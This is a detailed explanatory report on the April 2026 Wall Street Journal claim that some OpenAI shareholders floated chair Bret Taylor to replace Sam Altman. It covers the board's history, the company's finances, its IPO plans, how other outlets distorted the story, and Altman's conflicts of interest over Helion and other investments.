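# Bret Taylor as a possible replacement for Sam Altman at OpenAI, and his public support for Altman, April 2026

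## OpenAI, Sam Altman and Bret Taylor before April 2026

In mid-April 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some shareholders of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, privately doubted whether its chief executive, Sam Altman, should lead it through its stock market listing. They had floated Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, as a potential successor, according to a summary of the article in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). In the *Journal* article (the April report), Taylor called Altman "uniquely qualified to be leading this company". Altman was still chief executive in November 2026, and in September he had ruled out a listing that year, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.

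### What OpenAI is

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger research and products. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement that replaced this one on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Investors hold shares in OpenAI Group, but the Foundation controls it because it alone appoints the directors.

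The shareholders in the April report are therefore part-owners of a company that a nonprofit controls. When the 2025 restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. New share sales since then will have shrunk those percentages. "Some shareholders" could mean anyone from Microsoft to a former employee with a small holding.

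A company's board of directors hires and oversees its chief executive, and can dismiss them. Some shareholders proposed Taylor as Altman's replacement. Taylor also chairs the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, so he leads the body that would have to decide whether to replace Altman.

### The firing of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that its board was removing Altman as chief executive and that he would also leave the board. A review by the directors had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job, and the directors no longer had confidence in him. The announcement gave no example of what he had held back or misstated. People have used the phrase "consistently candid" about Altman ever since, including in press coverage of the April 2026 report.

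Greg Brockman, an OpenAI cofounder, lost the chairmanship the same day and was no longer a director, though he was to keep his job at the company. That left a board of four:

- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

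The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive while it looked for a permanent one. It called her "uniquely qualified for the role", and Taylor would say almost the same of Altman in 2026. Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch, had replaced Murati as interim chief executive by the time Altman came back a few days later.

In *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, Gordon (2023) recounts how the firing was reversed. Brockman quit in response to the firing, saying the board had not involved him in the decision. Late on Sunday Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman, and Sutskever, reportedly a key figure in the firing, publicly recanted. Late on Tuesday the two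 sides agreed in principle that Altman would return as chief executive under a new initial board of three: Taylor as chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director who remained from the board that had fired Altman.

Taylor was then best known as a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and a former chair of Twitter's board. He joined OpenAI's board as part of the settlement that restored Altman. Confino (2023), in *Larry Summers ... just joined OpenAI's board*, judged the new board more favourable to Altman than the old one. But the settlement also had to satisfy the outgoing directors, so this does not make Taylor Altman's appointee. Altman thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for working with him towards the settlement.

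Once Altman's return was settled, he and Taylor sent messages to staff, which OpenAI published. Altman named 17 colleagues, "and many more", as a leadership team "clearly ready to run the company without me", and joked that he was better at training successors than he had realised. Taylor promised a larger and more varied board with a non-voting observer from Microsoft, stronger governance, and an independent committee to oversee a review of what had happened. By December 8 the committee, made up of Taylor and Summers, had picked the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the review. One of Taylor's first jobs as chair was therefore to oversee an inquiry into Altman's dismissal.

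### The board in April 2026

Summers was gone by the time of the April report. He resigned in November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Metz (2025), in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*, reported. That left eight directors on the board of the OpenAI Foundation:

- Bret Taylor, chair
- Sam Altman, chief executive
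- Adam D'Angelo, of Quora
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and former chief executive of the Gates Foundation
- Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had led the National Security Agency
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor
- Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive

OpenAI classes everyone on this list except Altman as independent. The same people make up the board of OpenAI Group, except for Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI had also committed to moving a second director off the Group's board within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026.

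In April 2026, D'Angelo was the only independent director who had been on the board that fired Altman. The board grew again after the episode, in July, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed two heads of financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards.

### Money and competition in the spring of 2026

About two weeks before the April report, OpenAI closed its largest funding round to date. On March 31, OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, meaning that the valuation includes the new investment. When its restructuring closed five months earlier, OpenAI said the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a valuation of roughly $500 billion. The company's valuation had therefore risen by about 70% in five months.

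Three technology companies committed nine-tenths of OpenAI's $122 billion funding round. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon would owe $35 billion of its share, more than a quarter of the whole round, only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone. OpenAI also raised more than $3 billion from individuals, who invested through their banks, which gave more people a stake in who ran the company.

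OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, up from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024. It said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers. It also said business customers brought in more than 40% of revenue, and it expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year.

Anthropic, which develops the rival Claude models, was growing faster than OpenAI, mostly by selling to businesses. On April 6, Anthropic (2026) put its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's $2 billion a month comes to $24 billion on the same basis, so Anthropic had apparently overtaken it within a few months. The comparison is rough because each company chose which figure to publish and they may count revenue differently. But Anthropic had also doubled the number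 of business customers spending over $1 million a year, to more than 1,000, in less than two months. By August its run rate had passed $65 billion, ahead of OpenAI's latest reported figure, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).

Business Today recounts that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's top product executive, told staff in March to treat Anthropic's success as a warning and to concentrate on products for professional and business users. At the start of April, Simo and another senior executive went on leave for health reasons, and Brad Lightcap, the longtime chief operating officer, moved to a new role running special projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) called this a major change to the company's senior leadership before a listing that could come "as soon as this year".

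### The planned listing

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Until it holds one, OpenAI can sell shares only privately, under exemptions from US securities law. Before an IPO, a company must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, usually on Form S-1, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*. The company can file its S-1 confidentially at first, which lets it deal with the SEC's questions before outsiders see the document.

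Altman wanted OpenAI to list as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, but his finance chief, Sarah Friar, disagreed. Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, says that Friar thought the company was not organisationally ready for an IPO that year. She also reportedly questioned whether slowing revenue growth could support Altman's plans to spend an estimated $600 billion on servers. This account is second-hand, and it is not unusual for a finance chief to urge caution before an IPO. Still, it means that OpenAI's executives already disagreed about the timing of the listing when shareholders' reported doubts about Altman emerged.

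The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company* puts the planned valuation for the listing at around $850 billion, almost exactly what investors had agreed to in March. Shareholders who bought in that round would roughly break even if the listing went to plan, but their shares would be worth less than they paid if the public market valued the company lower.

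### Why investors look hard at a chief executive before a listing

Large private investors can question a company's managers and negotiate terms before they buy, but most members of the public cannot and depend heavily on what the company discloses. According to *Understanding the registration statement for your IPO*, a guide from the accounting firm RSM, an S-1 covers executive pay as well as financial statements and management's own analysis of the business. The SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* adds that a company must also supply any other information needed to keep its disclosures from being misleading. A company going public may therefore have to answer questions about its chief executive publicly that a private company could settle privately.

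Public companies' boards also typically restrict top executives' outside investments and pay them partly in company shares, as Business Today notes, so that executives gain when shareholders do. Altman had a large portfolio of outside investments and held no OpenAI shares in his own name. Investors preparing for an IPO would have had to ask about this even if relations between Altman and the board had always been smooth.

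Anyone thinking of buying OpenAI shares could also read on the company's website that an earlier board, which fired Altman in 2023, had found him less than candid. The months before a public filing were the natural time for existing shareholders to raise any doubts about him. If a company changes its chief executive before it files, it can present the new one to investors from the start instead of having to rewrite its disclosures and explain the change partway through.

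## What was reported about Taylor and the shareholders in April 2026

The April report was *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line*, an article by Berber Jin and Kate Clark that the *Wall Street Journal* published on April 16, 2026. The US House Oversight Committee (2026) cited it under that headline and date in a letter to Altman three weeks later. Other coverage followed on April 17, including a Business Today summary posted at 1:20 pm in India (3:50 am in New York).

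Jin and Clark wrote mainly about Altman's private investments and whether they conflicted with OpenAI's interests. Very little of the article was about who might succeed him. Jin discussed the story the next morning in a Wall Street Journal podcast episode, *Sam Altman's Tangled Web of Investments*. The paper's description of the episode mentioned Altman's finances but not Taylor or the shareholders.

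### The claim about a successor

Jin and Clark wrote, in a single sentence, that some shareholders had begun to question privately whether Altman should lead OpenAI through the turbulence of an IPO, and had floated Taylor as a potential successor. They attributed this to "people familiar with the matter".

The wording is cautious. To float a name is to suggest it tentatively and see how others respond, which is far short of demanding that a board appoint someone. The doubts were about a particular job, taking the company public, so a shareholder could hold them and still want Altman to stay at OpenAI in another role, or think him a good chief executive for a private company. "Begun to" suggests that the doubts were fairly new.

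Newspapers commonly use "people familiar with the matter" for sources who will not be named, and the plural implies at least two. They could have been the doubting shareholders, or advisers, OpenAI staff or other investors who had heard about the conversations. Jin and Clark presumably knew who their sources were and could judge how much they knew, but readers can't judge that or tell what the sources wanted. Someone who hoped to see Altman replaced would have had an obvious reason to talk to a reporter, but so would someone who was simply worried.

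Several things that a reader would need in order to judge how serious the challenge was are missing:

- how many shareholders had doubts, and who they were
- how much of the company they owned
- when they first suggested Taylor
- whether they took the idea to the board, to Altman or to Taylor, or only discussed it among themselves
- why they doubted Altman, and why they preferred Taylor
- whether Taylor had any interest in the job

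The longer summaries from Business Today and Oninvest do not include this information either, although Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO* covers the article's account of Altman's investments deal by deal.

How serious shareholders' doubts would be for Altman depends on how much of OpenAI the doubters owned. At the March valuation of $852 billion, shares worth $1 billion were just over 0.1% of the company. A few large investment funds could have had doubts about him while together owning less than 1%. The problem would be much more serious if the doubters included one of the companies that had recently committed tens of billions of dollars.

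Jin and Clark reported that OpenAI's leaders and largest investors said they supported Altman and credited him with the company's success. This suggests that the doubters were smaller shareholders, unless some of the large investors said something different in private. Oninvest hints at that possibility by writing that the major investors back Altman "publicly". It also describes Thrive Capital, a major OpenAI investor, as a staunch supporter of his.

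The funding round that closed in March suggests the same thing. On February 27, about seven weeks before the article appeared, OpenAI announced that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank would invest $110 billion. Altman was in charge, and a listing was already under discussion. Investors with grave doubts about a chief executive have a good opportunity to raise them before committing that much money, though the investment doesn't prove that these three wanted Altman to lead the company through its IPO.

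The article describes several things about Altman that could worry an investor, but the sentence about the shareholders does not attribute any of these worries to them. Jin and Clark described Altman's attempts to have OpenAI back companies in which he held stakes, such as the fusion startup Helion. They also wrote that he had handed over many of his management duties, and that OpenAI had scaled back projects he championed, including the video app Sora. The shareholders may have objected to something else, such as Altman's lack of enthusiasm for running a public company.

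Altman had said on a podcast in December 2025 that he was "zero percent" excited to be the chief executive of a public company. He was less negative about OpenAI going public, saying he was excited in some ways but thought it would be "really annoying" in others. In June 2026, Rogelberg (2026) repeated the remark in *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO* and reported that OpenAI was taking steps towards an IPO anyway.

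### What Taylor said

Taylor gave the *Journal* a one-sentence statement, which Business Today reproduced in full. He said he was fortunate to see every day why Altman was "uniquely qualified to be leading this company as we move into our next chapters".

Only an insider could have written the opening words, which a short quotation could easily omit. Taylor presented himself as someone who watched Altman at work, and he vouched for him on that basis. At the end of the sentence, he endorsed Altman for what came next as well as praising what he had already done. "Next chapters" could easily include the IPO, although Taylor did not mention one.

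He also did not mention the shareholders. In the statement, he did not deny that anyone had suggested him as a successor or promise to turn the job down, and it is unclear whether Jin and Clark had asked him about either. The *Journal* placed his words straight after the sentence that named him as a possible replacement. Business Today put the statement first, as an example of the support Altman enjoyed, and the shareholders' doubts after it. Both arrangements represent his words fairly, but the *Journal*'s makes them look more like a rebuttal.

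### How the story changed in the retelling

Oninvest quotes Taylor as calling Altman "uniquely qualified to lead this company through the next stage of its development". The meaning is recognisably Taylor's, but the wording is not. The site discloses that it used AI to translate the article and that a human editor checked the result. Taylor's sentence had evidently been translated from English into another language and back, losing his remark about seeing Altman's work every day. Altman's podcast quotation also changed, from "really annoying" to "very uncomfortable".

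The translation also introduced a more serious mistake. Oninvest calls Taylor "Salesforce chairman and former Salesforce co-CEO". Jin and Clark had called him board chair and former Salesforce co-CEO, and the translator, human or machine, seems to have attached both titles to Salesforce. Taylor had left Salesforce more than three years earlier. Salesforce (2022) announced in November 2022 that he would step down as vice chair and co-chief executive at the end of January 2023, leaving Marc Benioff as chair and chief executive.

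Because of this slip, Oninvest's readers missed the most important fact about Taylor, that he chairs OpenAI's board, and would have taken him for an outsider from another software company. The Decoder correctly identified him as a former co-chief executive of Salesforce and reported that he was a possible replacement for Altman and had publicly backed him. But it too left out his position at OpenAI, so its readers did not learn that he led the board that could dismiss Altman.

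The Decoder also wrote that Altman was facing "internal pushback", which normally suggests opposition from employees or other executives. Some shareholders do work at OpenAI, and Jin and Clark had reported that Altman's proposal to invest in Helion made some employees uneasy, but they did not say that employees wanted a new chief executive. The Decoder also left out the word "privately" and the support of the largest investors, which made the revolt sound stronger and more general than the *Journal* had described.

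Gizmodo's *OpenAI Investors Aren't Sure Sam Altman Is the Guy* went furthest. It opened with the incorrect claim that OpenAI's shareholders had fired Altman once before, and said they were thinking about doing it again. The nonprofit's board fired him in 2023, and Microsoft, the biggest outside investor, offered him a job within days. Gizmodo also described Taylor as the "current favorite" to take over and suggested that the board itself was looking for a replacement. Jin and Clark had mentioned neither a contest with a favourite nor a search by the board.

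Gizmodo also linked the investors' doubts to Altman being distracted by side projects, and treated his "zero percent" remark as a sign that he hated his job. Its article does not include Taylor's statement. Someone who read only this version would have thought that Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, was the front-runner to replace Altman, and would not have known that Taylor had just defended him.

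All of these outlets credited the *Journal*, and none claimed to have spoken to a shareholder, so the evidence that Taylor is a possible successor is still one sentence by Jin and Clark, based on unnamed sources.

### The two weeks before the article

By then, people were already asking whether Altman should stay. OpenAI's senior team had just changed, its finance chief reportedly doubted that the company was ready to go public, and a long magazine profile had revived old questions about Altman's honesty.

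On Friday, April 3, Fidji Simo told staff that she was taking medical leave after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a chronic condition she had spoken about publicly. According to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), she wrote that she had postponed medical tests and new treatments throughout her time at OpenAI to avoid missing a day of work, and had "pushed a little too far". In *Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI puts a spotlight*, Hinchliffe (2026) ranked her job among the most expansive in the technology industry.

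Simo named four executives to cover for her. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over product, including a planned "super app". Strategy chief Jason Kwon, finance chief Sarah Friar and revenue chief Denise Dresser took over the business side. The marketing chief, Kate Rouch, stepped down to look after her own health and hoped to return in a narrower role.

In the same reshuffle, Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects. According to Bloomberg, he would report directly to Altman, and one of his main tasks would be a joint venture with private equity firms to sell OpenAI's software to businesses. Axios put the venture's reported value at $10 billion before any new investment.

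Several outlets noticed that Altman was not one of the four people standing in for Simo. OpenAI told the *Journal* that he was concentrating on research, fundraising and securing computing capacity. A chief executive does not necessarily take over the work of an executive who goes on leave, and the reshuffle happened because people were ill, which has nothing to do with shareholders' confidence in Altman. But OpenAI was now preparing for a listing with several of its most senior people absent or in new jobs. Investors who already wondered about Altman's interest in day-to-day management would have had more reason for concern.

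Two days later, on Sunday, The Information published its story about Friar's doubts over a 2026 listing and Altman's spending plans. She had voiced them to some colleagues earlier in the year, according to a passage that the technology writer Ed Zitron quotes. Notebookcheck, relaying a Reuters summary, says the planned spending would be spread over five years. Business Today (2026) reported the next day that Friar was also worried about how quickly the company was using up its cash.

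The Information also described a poor working relationship between Friar and Altman. Friar had not reported to Altman since August 2025, when Simo joined the company, and Outlook Business says that she had been left out of important discussions about infrastructure and how to pay for it. Reuters could not verify the story independently, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its questions. Like the account about Taylor, this one comes from a single news organisation's unnamed sources. It is more specific, however, because it includes the executive's name, what she objected to and whom she told, while none of these details were given for the shareholders.

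On Monday, April 6, the *New Yorker* published its profile of Altman. Martin Peers, who writes a newsletter for The Information, discussed the profile and the Friar story in *OpenAI's Never-Ending Soap Opera*, and asked what the odds were of a management shake-up before the IPO. He doubted that Friar and Altman could credibly pitch the company to investors together. He thought Friar was more likely to leave, because Altman had already reduced her role. But the profile had reinforced longstanding questions about whether people could trust Altman, and Peers wrote that it might suggest OpenAI "would be better off if he left".

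A business columnist was therefore discussing Altman's departure in print ten days before the *Journal* reported that shareholders were discussing it in private. This makes the *Journal*'s claim easier to believe but less significant. At least some OpenAI shareholders had probably read the same news and had the same thought. Some of what Jin and Clark's sources had heard may have been shareholders talking about that week's headlines, and Taylor, as chair and a former chief executive, was the obvious name to mention. It would be more significant if a group of investors had been planning to replace Altman, but the article gives no details showing that.

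### Later reporting

Within a fortnight, in late April, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI's growth was slowing and that it had missed its own revenue targets, and shares in companies tied to OpenAI fell. Fortune (2026) reported drops of 7% for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and nearly 10% for SoftBank. Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management told Fortune that the story was true but that people were over-analysing it, since OpenAI was still growing. Friar told Bloomberg that OpenAI was beating its plan.

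Figures like these would be a much more conventional reason for a shareholder to question a chief executive than his private investments are. They became public too late to explain the doubts the *Journal* reported on April 16, although some large shareholders may have known about them earlier.

The *Journal*'s writers kept asking about Altman's future but did not return to Taylor. In early May the columnist Tim Higgins, in *The lore of Sam Altman is being tested like never before* (2026), asked whether Altman was the right person to take OpenAI to the next level. He pointed to Travis Kalanick, who lost the top job at Uber amid scandals before it went public. Higgins cited Jin's reporting on the missed revenue targets, but not Jin's earlier report that shareholders had doubts and had a successor in mind. He also disclosed that News Corp, which owns the *Journal*, has a licensing deal with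 OpenAI.

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, relied heavily on the April article in his letter of May 8, which asked OpenAI for documents about its conflict-of-interest policies. He did not mention Taylor or the shareholders who had doubts. A few days later Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin covered the letter for the *Journal* in *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO* (2026). They described the April article as being about Altman's efforts to have OpenAI back companies he had invested in. Jin co-wrote both articles, and the later one does not repeat the claim about a successor.

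No other news organisation appears to have confirmed that claim from its own sources, and no shareholder seems to have said publicly that they suggested Taylor. Neither OpenAI nor Taylor seems to have denied it. The lack of confirmation is not strong evidence against the *Journal*'s report, because investors in a private company have good reasons to keep such conversations quiet, particularly if they want to stay on good terms with its chief executive and buy more shares later.

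## Altman's outside investments, his pay and the doubts about him

Altman holds no OpenAI shares in his own name, but he has stakes in hundreds of startups, some of which do business with OpenAI. This creates a conflict of interest, because he can gain personally from decisions he makes or influences on OpenAI's behalf.

The same problem had contributed to his firing in 2023. Some of the directors who voted to remove him felt they could not judge how he might profit from OpenAI's deals because he had not properly disclosed his investments, according to Business Today's summary of the *Journal*'s reporting.

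Much more about Altman's holdings became public on May 12, 2026, less than four weeks after the April report. While Altman was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had dealt with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) lists his largest stakes at the end of 2025 as $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs.

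The size of a deal is a poor guide to how serious Altman's conflict of interest is. OpenAI had a $10 billion computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, less than 0.1% of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. His Helion stake was worth about two-fifths of that estimate.

### Helion

Helion, based in Everett, Washington, aims to build nuclear fusion power plants. Nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially, and in May 2026 Helion had no revenue. Altman, a friend of its founders, recruited the company into the startup programme Y Combinator and became chairman of its board in 2015. In 2021 he invested $375 million of his own money in Helion's $500 million funding round, according to GeekWire.

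Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed a first agreement in 2024, which he said gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy Helion's power in the future. By the time he testified, OpenAI had not bought or received any.

In January 2025 Helion raised $425 million at a $5.4 billion valuation, according to *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026). Altman invested again and asked SoftBank to back the company. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was then negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal personally, which surprised some of his staff.

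SoftBank may simply have liked Helion. One of its funds invested again in 2026, at nearly three times the earlier valuation. But a company negotiating for a large stake in OpenAI has an obvious reason to listen when OpenAI's chief executive recommends another investment. If SoftBank invested partly to please Altman, he gained from his position at OpenAI without OpenAI spending anything.

Altman next proposed that OpenAI invest its own money in Helion, which had fallen behind on its commitments to demonstrate a breakthrough and was running low on cash. Helion hoped to raise about $1 billion. OpenAI would have provided roughly half of it, at a valuation of around $35 billion, more than six times Helion's valuation in January 2025.

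The figures from the trial make it possible to estimate what this would have meant for him. His stake was worth about $1.65 billion when Helion's last valuation was $5.4 billion, which implies that he owned about 31% of the company. (In court he agreed that he owned roughly a third.)

| Valuation of Helion | Where the valuation comes from | Value of a 31% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion | Funding round of January 2025 | $1.65 billion |
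| $15 billion | Smaller round planned in April 2026 | about $4.6 billion |
| $35 billion | Altman's proposal to OpenAI | about $10.7 billion |

This is only an illustration, and it ignores dilution (the fall in each owner's percentage when a company issues new shares), which would have reduced the last two figures slightly. Altman also might not have been able to sell his shares at these prices. A private company's valuation is usually the price of its newest shares applied to all of them, so a few investors who buy a small part of the company can set it.

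On these assumptions, OpenAI would have paid $500 million for about 1.4% of Helion, and the round would have added about $9 billion to the paper value of Altman's stake, some 18 times what OpenAI spent. As a buyer, OpenAI would have wanted a low valuation, while Altman, as an existing owner, stood to gain from a high one.

OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology was viable. Some stayed out of an internal Slack channel set up to discuss the investment because they worried that their comments "might wind up in court". The House Oversight Committee later quoted this passage from the April report.

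OpenAI turned the investment down even though Altman, its chief executive, wanted it. This is the best evidence in his defence, or at least in defence of the company's safeguards. The refusal also looks sensible in hindsight, because other investors soon bought into Helion at less than half the valuation he had proposed.

A separate agreement gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams. In March 2026, Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*, citing Axios, described talks about guaranteeing OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's output, with 5 gigawatts by 2030. If those two figures refer to the same supply, Helion would have to produce 40 gigawatts in total by 2030. That is 80 times the capacity of the plant it has agreed to develop with the steelmaker Nucor, and Helion is still building its first power plant.

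OpenAI's right to buy power from Helion probably costs it little if Helion never produces any, though the full terms are not public. The contract was useful to Helion straight away because the company cited it in talks with prospective investors. OpenAI's name was therefore helping to raise the value of Altman's stake even after OpenAI had declined to invest.

Without OpenAI's $500 million, Helion cut its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. In June it announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and in September it added $35 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). If Altman neither bought nor sold shares, his stake was then worth about $4.6 billion, nearly $3 billion more than at the end of 2025.

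Thrive Capital, the OpenAI investor that strongly supports Altman, led the round. This makes the valuation weaker evidence of Helion's worth than if an investor without ties to him had led it. But several investors without such an obvious connection also took part, including Lux Capital and Bill Ford, the executive chair of Ford Motor.

Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, but in September 2026 Stiffler described that timeline as uncertain. A week earlier, Neuhauser reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) that the company was hedging on when it would sell fusion power.

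The proposed $500 million investment was modest for OpenAI's shareholders, at about 0.4% of what OpenAI raised in the round it closed in March. They would have had more reason to worry about Altman's judgement, since he had wanted OpenAI to pay a very high price for shares in a company that was short of cash and that he partly owned.

### Stoke Space and Merge Labs

In the summer of 2025 Altman approached Stoke Space, a company in Kent, Washington, that is developing a fully reusable rocket. According to Goel, in *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?*, one idea was for OpenAI to eventually gain a controlling stake through a series of investments, which could have cost billions of dollars. The pitch included building data centres in space, and the deal would have put Altman in direct competition with Musk's SpaceX.

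The *Journal* reported the talks in December 2025, when they were no longer active. Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, was already known to have invested in Stoke. The April report added that his family also had a stake, held through its investment firm, Hydrazine. Business Today says Altman's husband made the investment, while the *Journal* describes Altman himself as an investor through Hydrazine. The size of the stake is not public, so what he would have gained cannot be estimated.

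As with Helion, Altman wanted OpenAI to invest a large sum in Stoke, a company in which he had an interest. Stoke was further from OpenAI's main business than Helion, and Altman himself seems to have doubted the idea behind the deal. In February 2026 he called data centres in space "ridiculous", which surprised some people involved in the negotiations.

Altman also helped to establish Merge Labs, which develops brain-computer interfaces and competes with Musk's Neuralink. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs and that the two would work together on AI. Altman sits on Merge Labs' board but owns no shares in the company, so he would not profit directly if OpenAI's support made it more valuable. However, he has responsibilities to both companies, and their interests could differ over the price of an investment or how much of OpenAI's research to share.

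### How recusal worked

Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and recused himself from decisions where appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reported. A day earlier, Taylor had told the same court that Altman was "forthright" about his involvement in other companies.

Molo asked Altman what recusal meant in practice. Altman replied that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He said that he had not signed the 2024 agreement with Helion and was "recused from it on both sides". He knew the companies had made another agreement in March 2026 but was not familiar with its details.

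This definition covers only the final decision on a deal. Somebody first has to suggest the deal and persuade colleagues to consider it. Altman did this with Helion in 2022, when he recommended it to the board, and again when he proposed the $500 million investment. Employees then had to assess a proposal that they knew the head of their company supported and would profit from. Some of them were afraid to discuss it in writing, which suggests that his absence from the final decision did not make them feel free to be frank.

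Barring Altman from suggesting such deals would not necessarily be better. He had spent years on Helion's board and knew far more about the company than most people at OpenAI, which needs enormous amounts of electricity. A chief executive with useful contacts should be able to mention them, but the directors then need to know exactly what he owns, and someone independent of him needs to check the price.

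Finding such a person may have been difficult, because Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also invested in Helion, according to Mathur, and owns part of Altman's family fund, according to the House Oversight Committee's letter. If Altman had stepped aside and left a Helion deal to Brockman, his most senior colleague, Brockman would also have had a personal interest in it. It is not clear whether Brockman took part in any of these decisions, or whether the directors or OpenAI's executives turned down the investment.

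Altman himself took part in negotiating OpenAI's deal to pay Reddit for its content, which GeekWire values at $200 million. The deal came two months after Reddit went public in March 2024, when his shares in the company were worth more than $600 million on the first day. Molo called his involvement an "obvious conflict".

He answered that the deal grew out of mediation under the threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. Other people were in the room with him, and the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". If the board knew about his shares and asked him to negotiate anyway, he did not deceive it. But most people would not expect someone who had recused himself to be negotiating the terms. (He had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025.)

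After Altman returned in 2023, OpenAI's new board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an audit committee to review potential conflicts among directors and officers, including him. The board did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy allowed Altman to propose a deal and then withdraw from the decision, or whether this was his own interpretation. They also cannot tell whether he had to report his family's stake in Stoke or his request that SoftBank invest in Helion.

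In March 2026 Altman left Helion's board so that Helion and OpenAI could explore a larger partnership. This removed part of his conflict of interest, because as a director he had been responsible for getting Helion the best possible terms, while "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went to securing energy and computing power. He said openly that he would keep his financial interest in Helion and would still recuse himself from negotiations. By then, more than three years had passed since he first recommended Helion to OpenAI's board.

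### Altman's pay

OpenAI paid Altman $66,000 in 2024, the latest year with figures available. His low pay dates from the company's origins as a nonprofit. He did not need the money, but a chief executive's pay is also meant to give him a reason to put the company first, and Altman's gave him very little. At the end of 2025, a 1% rise in the value of Helion would have made him about $16.5 million richer, or 250 times his salary, while the same rise in the value of OpenAI would have earned him almost nothing directly.

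Altman has also pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan line of credit, which he uses to make further investments. Lenders often ask for more collateral when pledged shares lose value, so he may have another reason to care how much the shares are worth.

None of this shows that Altman favours his outside investments over OpenAI. People work hard for reasons other than money, and running OpenAI has made him one of the best-known executives in the world. "I'm doing this because I love it," he told a Senate hearing in 2023. There is also a case for not giving shares to the head of a company like OpenAI, which has a public mission and is controlled by a nonprofit. A chief executive without shares has less reason to sacrifice the mission for a higher share price.

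Altman's lack of shares made some people trust him less. At the trial, Molo suggested that Altman had misled the Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman acknowledged an indirect stake through an investment by Y Combinator, Tech Brew reported. He later described it as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure", and a stake that small would hardly affect his decisions. The stake was awkward mainly because he had presented himself as having no financial interest in the company.

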